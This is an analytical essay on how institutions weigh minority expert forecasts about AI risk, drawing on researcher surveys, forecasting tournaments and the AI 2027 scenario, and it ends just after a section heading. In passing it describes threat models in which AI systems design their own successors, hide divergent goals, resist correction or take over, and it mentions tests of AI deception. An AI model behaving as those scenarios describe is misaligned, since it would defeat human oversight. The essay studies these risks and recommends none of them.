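# How institutions respond to minority expert forecasts about AI risk

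## What a minority forecast is and what a proper hearing involves

When governments, companies and international bodies ask experts to forecast uncertain dangers, the experts seldom agree. The institutions tend to rely on the majority view or an average and set aside the outlying forecasts. This is often sensible, but occasionally the minority turns out to have been right, about an attack or an epidemic for example, and an inquiry examines why nobody listened. Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. Some researchers expect AI systems to escape human control, others think this very unlikely, and institutions have to decide what to do before anyone knows who is right.

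A minority forecast is a prediction held by only a small share of the experts whom an institution consults or could consult. A dissenter is someone inside or outside the institution who states such a forecast to it. Whether a forecast is a minority one depends on how many experts hold it, not on the probability it assigns. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how likely "rapid" progress was by 2030, meaning AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave 14% on average, and about three quarters of them gave 20% or less. The ordinary view was therefore that rapid progress was improbable but possible, and an economist who put it at 70% would have held a minority forecast.

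### A minority of whom, and on which question

The same opinion can be common in one group and disreputable in another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking about AI systems that take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Every participant at a frontier company (one of the few firms that build the most capable models) reported regular internal discussion of the idea, and some said that their leaders encouraged it. In universities, raising the subject carried a professional risk. One doctoral student said that anyone who did so might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample is small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part and some of them had already published on self-improving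 AI. The interviews are still credible evidence of what people feel able to say at work.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list captured on the day of publication by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 533 names from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. These counts cannot establish a majority without the number of staff who saw the statement and declined to sign, but they do show that the concern is not marginal inside those firms.

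In such a company, the dissenter may be the sceptic. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, a dead end on the way to superintelligence. In an interview summarised by Small (2026) in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, LeCun said the company's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". The Decoder quotes him as sure that many people at Meta would have preferred the world not to hear this opinion. This is LeCun's side of a quarrel, but the position he describes is recognisably a dissenter's.

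*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says published growth forecasts vary enormously because AI researchers anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work), while economists typically do not. The survey by Karger and colleagues only partly supports this contrast. Economists in the survey gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and disagreement within each group was larger than disagreement between groups. An institution that invites one economist and one AI researcher therefore cannot assume it has heard the full range of views.

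Whether a forecast counts as a minority one also depends on which experts form the reference group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it around 2050. Amodei told the World Economic Forum that AI better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted his remark with the slower timeline of most experts. A government that consulted the panel would consider Amodei's date a minority forecast, even if Anthropic's staff found it unremarkable.

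A person who holds a minority view on one question may agree with the majority on another. Most respondents to Karger and colleagues expected large advances in AI capabilities by 2030, yet their median forecast for annual US economic growth was about 2.5%. Someone who expected both the advances and growth above 10% would have shared the majority view on capabilities but been nearly alone on growth. Expert opinion also changes over time. Among experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's panel twice, nine months apart, the share who thought AI most likely to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%.

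### From warning to response

A forecast becomes a warning when someone presents it to people who could act on it. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) found surprisingly little consensus among US intelligence agencies on how to define a warning. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why officials notice and largely accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Recipients have to notice a warning, understand it, believe it, give it priority over other business and act on it, and they can fail at any one of these steps.

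Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the relevant signals went unnoticed because they were buried in noise, according to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight bias*, which draws on Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack. Officials can also notice a warning but misunderstand it. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) suggests that senior European officials underestimated the coronavirus partly because they had planned for influenza and interpreted the warnings with that disease in mind. In other cases, officials understand a warning but distrust its source. Meyer, citing a New York Times investigation, adds that US officials discounted some of the coronavirus warnings because they suspected political bias about China.

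Warnings are believed more often than they are given priority. The President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001 warned of al-Qaeda five weeks before the attacks of 11 September, when a new administration had other foreign policy aims. The Cipher Brief, a trade publication on intelligence, lists it among valid warnings that never led to a decision. Warnings can also fail at the stage of action. According to the Reuters account that Meyer cites, British officials in early 2020 did not examine lockdown in depth because they at first found the lockdowns in China and Italy inconceivable. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, describes a more mundane obstacle in conflict prevention: in some places, the data show violence close to breaking out, but nobody has the means to respond quickly.

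Warners also bear responsibility for some of these failures, because a minister cannot give priority to a danger that its discoverer mentions only in passing. Meyer finds that many warnings were vague or heavily hedged, and that warners often left out the likelihood, timing and scale of what they expected.

### Four outcomes, and the one that people study

A warning may or may not persuade its recipients, and the event may or may not follow. That gives four outcomes.

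| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipients heed the warning** | Preparation limits the harm, or proves too weak | The response prevented the event, or the danger was never there |
| **Recipients do not heed it** | The ignored true warning | Recipients were right to dismiss it, or were lucky |

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. Taken literally, this definition also covers a warning that led to successful prevention. In 2001 governments acted to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia, which Meyer treats as a success for prevention. In 2009 the United Kingdom prepared for a swine flu that turned out much milder than expected, and critics accused it of overreacting. In both cases officials acted and the worst did not happen. Distinguishing successful prevention from a false alarm requires judging what would have happened without the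 action, which no record can fully show. The top left cell is also ambiguous. The US and UK governments publicised intelligence about Russian plans before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the invasion went ahead. Engelsberg Ideas' *Knowing Russia was going to invade Ukraine was not enough* concludes that a warning must be both believed and acted upon, though even prompt action may not stop a determined invader.

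Most of what people know about neglected warnings comes from the bottom left cell, because disasters lead to inquiries. If an institution dismisses 90 warnings in a decade and four of the events occur, a researcher who starts from the four disasters will find a dissenter who was right and a manager who would not listen in every case. Yet only four of the 90 dismissed warnings, or 4.4%, were true. The researcher can't learn this base rate, the share of all dismissed warnings that were true, by studying only the disasters. Nor can the researcher tell whether managers behaved differently in those four cases. If they were just as curt about the other 86 warnings, curtness does not distinguish a bad dismissal from a good one. Researchers may also misjudge the warnings themselves. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that earlier research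 on conflict prevention over-counted warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was before it happened, adds to the distortion. Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. People remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. In experiments Fischhoff published in 1975, readers who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) summarises the effect as "creeping determinism", in which the reported outcome comes to look relatively inevitable.

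Some upward revision is legitimate. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. The first four draws, with each ball put back, yield two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is one half. If the fifth ball is blue, that tells us something about the mix, and the estimated chance of blue should rise (to four sevenths, if every mix was equally likely at the start). The bias consists of raising the estimate by more than the new evidence justifies and failing to notice that it has changed.

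Direct replications of the 1975 result have been mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and only a small effect when they pooled all comparisons. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, did reproduce the bias, both when people recalled their own estimates and when separate groups judged with and without knowing the outcome. The effect is probably real, but its size in any one setting is uncertain. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, reports that warning people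 about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. This gives institutions a practical reason to write down what each expert predicted, and why, before the outcome is known.

### Three claims about AI

Karger and colleagues observe that arguments about AI and the economy often treat three questions as one: how far capabilities will advance, how that advance will affect the economy, and which policies would be best. Arguments about AI risk mix similar questions. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A catastrophe forecast is a probability that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A proposal to pause or regulate AI development is not a forecast, since it also depends on costs, values and whether the measure would work.

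People who warn of catastrophe fear that AI systems will start to design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. If the goals of such systems differ from what their developers intended, people could lose the ability to correct or stop them. The difference may stay hidden until the systems have more autonomy. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also feared that the first company or state to automate AI research would gain a lasting hold on power.

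Agreement on one of these claims does not imply agreement on another. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments) expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, and were more inclined to think that AI's overall effect on the United States would be good (69.8% against 57.5%). Of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group split over whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response. Public statements also differ. One from October 2025 called on the leading laboratories to halt their pursuit of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely (Fortune, 2025). "Pacing the Frontier", which grew out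 of related fears, asked no company to slow down yet. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, records disagreement about how likely runaway automation of AI research is, but still concludes that the possibility warrants preparation now.

Treating claims about the pace of AI, the risk of catastrophe and the right remedy as a single claim can lead people to trust a warning too much or too little. A researcher who was right about pace may be trusted on extinction more than the record justifies. Several minority forecasts about pace have come true, but forecasts of catastrophe remain untested and depend on further premises, including that developers will fail to notice or correct dangerous goals. Meyer notes that people who give warnings can also lose credibility by proposing measures that politicians consider unfeasible. An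 official who finds a pause unthinkable may decide for that reason alone that the danger is imaginary.

### What a proper hearing requires

An institution has to judge a forecast before the outcome is known, so it can only ask whether the forecast is well founded. A badly reasoned forecast can prove correct by luck, and a well-founded one can fail, though a forecast of 10% does not fail merely because the event does not happen. Judging whether a forecast is well founded is unusually difficult with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI itself, and that their survey answers shift substantially with the framing of the question. Seniority is a weak substitute for a track record, so institutions have to rely more on the evidence and each step of the argument.

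An institution gives a minority forecast a proper hearing when it records the forecast, has someone competent in the subject answer it on its merits, and weighs it in the decision, whether or not it accepts the forecast. Meyer cites the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse as an expert who was content to be "heard and understood" and did not seek to have his advice accepted or acted upon. A proper hearing requires more than understanding the forecast but less than accepting it. The open discussions that researchers described inside AI companies may meet none of the three conditions if nobody writes the forecast down, replies to it or considers it in a decision.

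Weighing the forecast is the least obvious condition of a proper hearing. Suppose most advisers put the chance of a disaster at 1%, a dissenter puts it at 30%, and the decision-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that the dissenter has the better model. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. The estimate has nearly quadrupled, even though the decision-maker still thinks the dissenter is probably wrong. That might justify a cheap precaution that 1% would not, but not an expensive one.

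What institutions can owe is limited because senior officials, in Meyer's description, receive warnings from every side, usually tied to requests for money, and cannot commission a study of each. A vague warning may deserve only a request for a date, a probability and a mechanism. Meyer does ask leaders to make clear who is responsible for acting or declining to act, to question reassuring experts as hard as alarming ones, and to protect those who warn from punishment. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports that Meyer also hopes decision-makers who take no preventive action could be held to account for rejecting warnings from trustworthy and authoritative sources. That requires a written reason for the rejection, which would also let the dissenter see which premise the institution disputed and come back if the evidence on it changes.

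## What AI experts forecast and how the forecasts have turned out

The share of AI researchers who forecast a catastrophe depends on how high a probability is counted and on which question they answered. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers on the subject since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, but 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Only one in ten gave at least 25%, so a researcher who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe belongs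 to a small minority.

Some researchers who have worked at leading AI companies put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records two other estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

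The forecasts of 10%, 50% and 70% are not directly comparable. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and Williams's 70% covers three, while Irving gave no period for the 50% figure. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's forecast comes to about 1% a year and Williams's to about 33%, roughly thirty times as high. Williams's forecast also applies only if neither governments nor companies intervene.

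### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about extinction, giving each respondent one of three wordings at random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question before the event began.

| Chance that... | Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
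| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 researchers | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 researchers | 5% | 14.4% |
| future AI advances, if "unimpeded", cause it | Harvard audience | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question. Each researcher saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent, but random samples of one profession should not differ in this direction if its members had settled estimates. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included example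 odds of other unlikely events.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys by noting that all versions of the question drew similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. This is a fair defence of the median, but the share of researchers who gave at least 10% is less stable, ranging from 38% to 51% across the questions. An official could therefore accurately tell a minister that either a minority or a majority of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, depending on the question cited.

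The Harvard figures are probably much higher mainly because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The paper also points to the added word "unimpeded", the use of answer bands and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Alarm is typical among experts when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. Their definition of catastrophe included any event causing more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, both far short of extinction.

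Asking people to rank their fears makes concern about extinction look smaller. In a survey that Elizabeth Gibney reported in Nature in April 2026, 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something nearly certain to do some harm. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about particular dangers, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

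Researchers' policy preferences are separate from their forecasts. In 2023, 35% of the researchers said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not measure a trend. People can also want slower progress because they are concerned about jobs or misuse.

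Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of respondents was similar to the mix of people invited, but within each group, those who replied may have held different views from those who did not.

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and answers to the direct questions about extinction barely changed. Researchers evidently did not treat faster progress as a reason to expect disaster, although the 2023 round drew on more venues, which complicates the comparison.

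### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these shares add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. An institution that counts these people as either simply concerned or simply dismissive will misreport their opinion.

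Respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that operators can always switch them off. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

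The respondents who were least worried about AI also knew the least about the theory behind the worry. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that people who communicate about AI safety should explain such concepts first. But the correlation does not show that learning the concepts makes people more worried, because people who already fear AI have more reason to study them. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

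Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same division by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They compared Yann LeCun, who according to Field puts the risk at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. About three quarters of the conclusions in the interviews rested partly on premises that the speakers never stated and the models had to infer, which is a weakness of the method. If the comparison is right, scored forecasts can help settle the dispute about speed but not the one about recovery.

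### The persuasion tournament

The best-documented test of expert forecasts about AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade those who disagreed. In the institute's original report, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

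Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Koçak and colleagues note that a later adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly investigated their disagreement, also did little to bring their views closer.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

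| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

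The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the evidence for the experts' picture of AI progress is closer to that of one surprise than of four. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of that picture. Neither group expected these results, and a minister who had followed the experts instead of the superforecasters would still have thought an olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely.

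On green technology, the experts' higher expectations made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected more of new technology in general and been lucky about AI.

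The scoring is also of little help to institutions in choosing whom to trust about extinction. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not outperform the trend line.

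### Forecasts overtaken by events

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) appear in the previous section. AI has repeatedly progressed faster than the panel's near-term forecasts. At the end of 2025 the panel predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

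That result rested on five correct answers out of 15, and earlier models had already solved three of those problems, so this single benchmark score may exaggerate how surprising the progress was. But a forecast from spring 2026 fared no better. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes with a given success rate. The median expert expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

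The superforecasters' views have since moved closer to the experts', and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. In the same survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. An institution's label for a forecaster is therefore a poor guide to whether that person expects fast or slow progress.

On average, the panel's experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The two are different because an expert certain that rapid progress would not occur could still expect a quarter of the panel to think it had. After criticism, the institute changed the wording of its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

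Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of actual AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

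The largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 survey had implied roughly 2050, so researchers seem to have become slightly more cautious on this question, although the two figures may not have been calculated in quite the same way. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before the median date, but formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

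Very few people had predicted this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most confident quarter of the expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would help with a Millennium problem by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave a 30% chance. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, despite expecting faster progress than most.

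Todd's explanation of his own mistakes probably applies to others. At the start of 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On the usual curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but someone who counts percentage points will see a negligible gain and expect the next one to be small as well. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, for the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 94% by September.

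This scorecard comes from a participant who had argued for fast progress, and it covers a period in which progress was fast. Anyone who always predicts acceleration will score well in such a period and badly in a slower one. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### AI 2027 and its authors

Among individual forecasters, people most often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's record in support of a minority forecast. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which he foresaw models reasoning in written steps and American restrictions on AI chip exports. The essay was impressive, but it did not give a probability for each claim, so nobody can score it as the institute scored its tournament. Many people publish predictions about technology, so one striking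 success among them is weak evidence of skill.

His later work is easier to check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would happen that year. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median can be much later than their most likely year if they think a long delay is quite possible.

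In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes expected to take ten months took about fifteen. Averaging the same predictions differently gave 75% or 84%. In July, with more data, they raised the main estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

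The forecasters graded themselves, but they published their method and an unflattering main result. Their scenario was too fast by a third, a much smaller error than the tournament's on olympiad gold or the researchers' on mathematics. By that measure it was among the more accurate public forecasts of its time, though a government that planned for its exact dates would have been early.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks worth three years of human work. He cut this to one year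 because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the original method was weak, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

Three months later the same group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a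 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate. METR had judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Treating this as 80% of a doubling gives a speed-up from AI of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7 times, which would put events five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. The same arithmetic then gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times, which is modest at the low end. An institution can take the November forecast seriously, given the forecasters' record, and still ask for it to be recalculated with the lower number.

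### Bold forecasts that missed

An institution could find dissenters who were wrong about AI as well as some who were right. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) compares this forecast with the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hospitals that followed his advice would have worsened a serious shortage of radiologists.

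By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five well-known predictions and judged four of them wrong. The four were Hinton's, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This one-in-five success rate is not a base rate for AI forecasts, since the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and has AI models check the verdicts. The Ledger also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. A year's delay may matter little to a government deciding whether to prepare, but an investor or a hospital planner could lose a great deal by acting too early.

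Hinton seemed to be forecasting whether software could read a scan as well as a doctor, but his mistake was partly about how many radiologists hospitals would employ, and the Ledger graded him on employment. Employment also depends on law, liability, demand and the rest of a radiologist's job.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

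The record so far fits this position fairly well. Nearly all the big surprises came in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer or an expert can check the answer, while economic output and employment have hardly changed. The record also fits the position of the AI Futures Project, which expects the large effects to come after AI has automated AI research. The two camps disagree mainly about what happens next, and the past few years of benchmark scores do not show which is right. Rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is some evidence of adoption, but firms can spend heavily on a tool for years before it changes how much they produce.

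### From capability to catastrophe

A correct capability forecast should still raise a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic sees a 20% chance that very powerful AI will exist by a certain date and a 2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a combined chance of 0.4%. A dissenter who puts the two chances at 80% and 50% arrives at 40%. If the AI exists by that date, the sceptic's estimate should rise fivefold to 2%, and the dissenter's should rise to 50%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of 25, because the AI's arrival does not test either person's view of what it will do.

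Evidence about that second step has to come from other sources, such as tests of whether AI systems deceive their operators or resist correction, and whether developers notice when they do. Someone who was right about benchmark scores may also understand these matters well. In the tournament, there was no sign that accuracy on short-term questions was associated with any particular view of long-term risk, but there were few AI questions on which to test this. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them, again about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

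Some catastrophe forecasts will be easier to test than others. Three uneventful years without regulation or a slowdown would count heavily against Williams's 70%. Hubinger's estimate is harder to discredit, because a 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a 90% chance that humanity survives it. Nor could anyone confirm an extinction forecast that came true, since there would be no survivors.

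The AI Forecast Ledger marks only one prediction as correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's that AI would win a mathematics olympiad gold medal by 2025. He had bet on it against Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In November 2026 Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. An institution that judged the two by their bet would trust Yudkowsky's warning and discount Christiano's, but the result of a mathematics contest has no bearing on whether people could keep control of such systems.

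## Models of why a true warning can be ignored

An institution can ignore a true warning even when everyone involved reasons well. The danger may seem too improbable to justify acting, or the warning may look like many false ones. The audience may have reason to suspect exaggeration, and experts who privately agree with the warning may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Economists and statisticians have simple models of each situation.

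### The cost of acting

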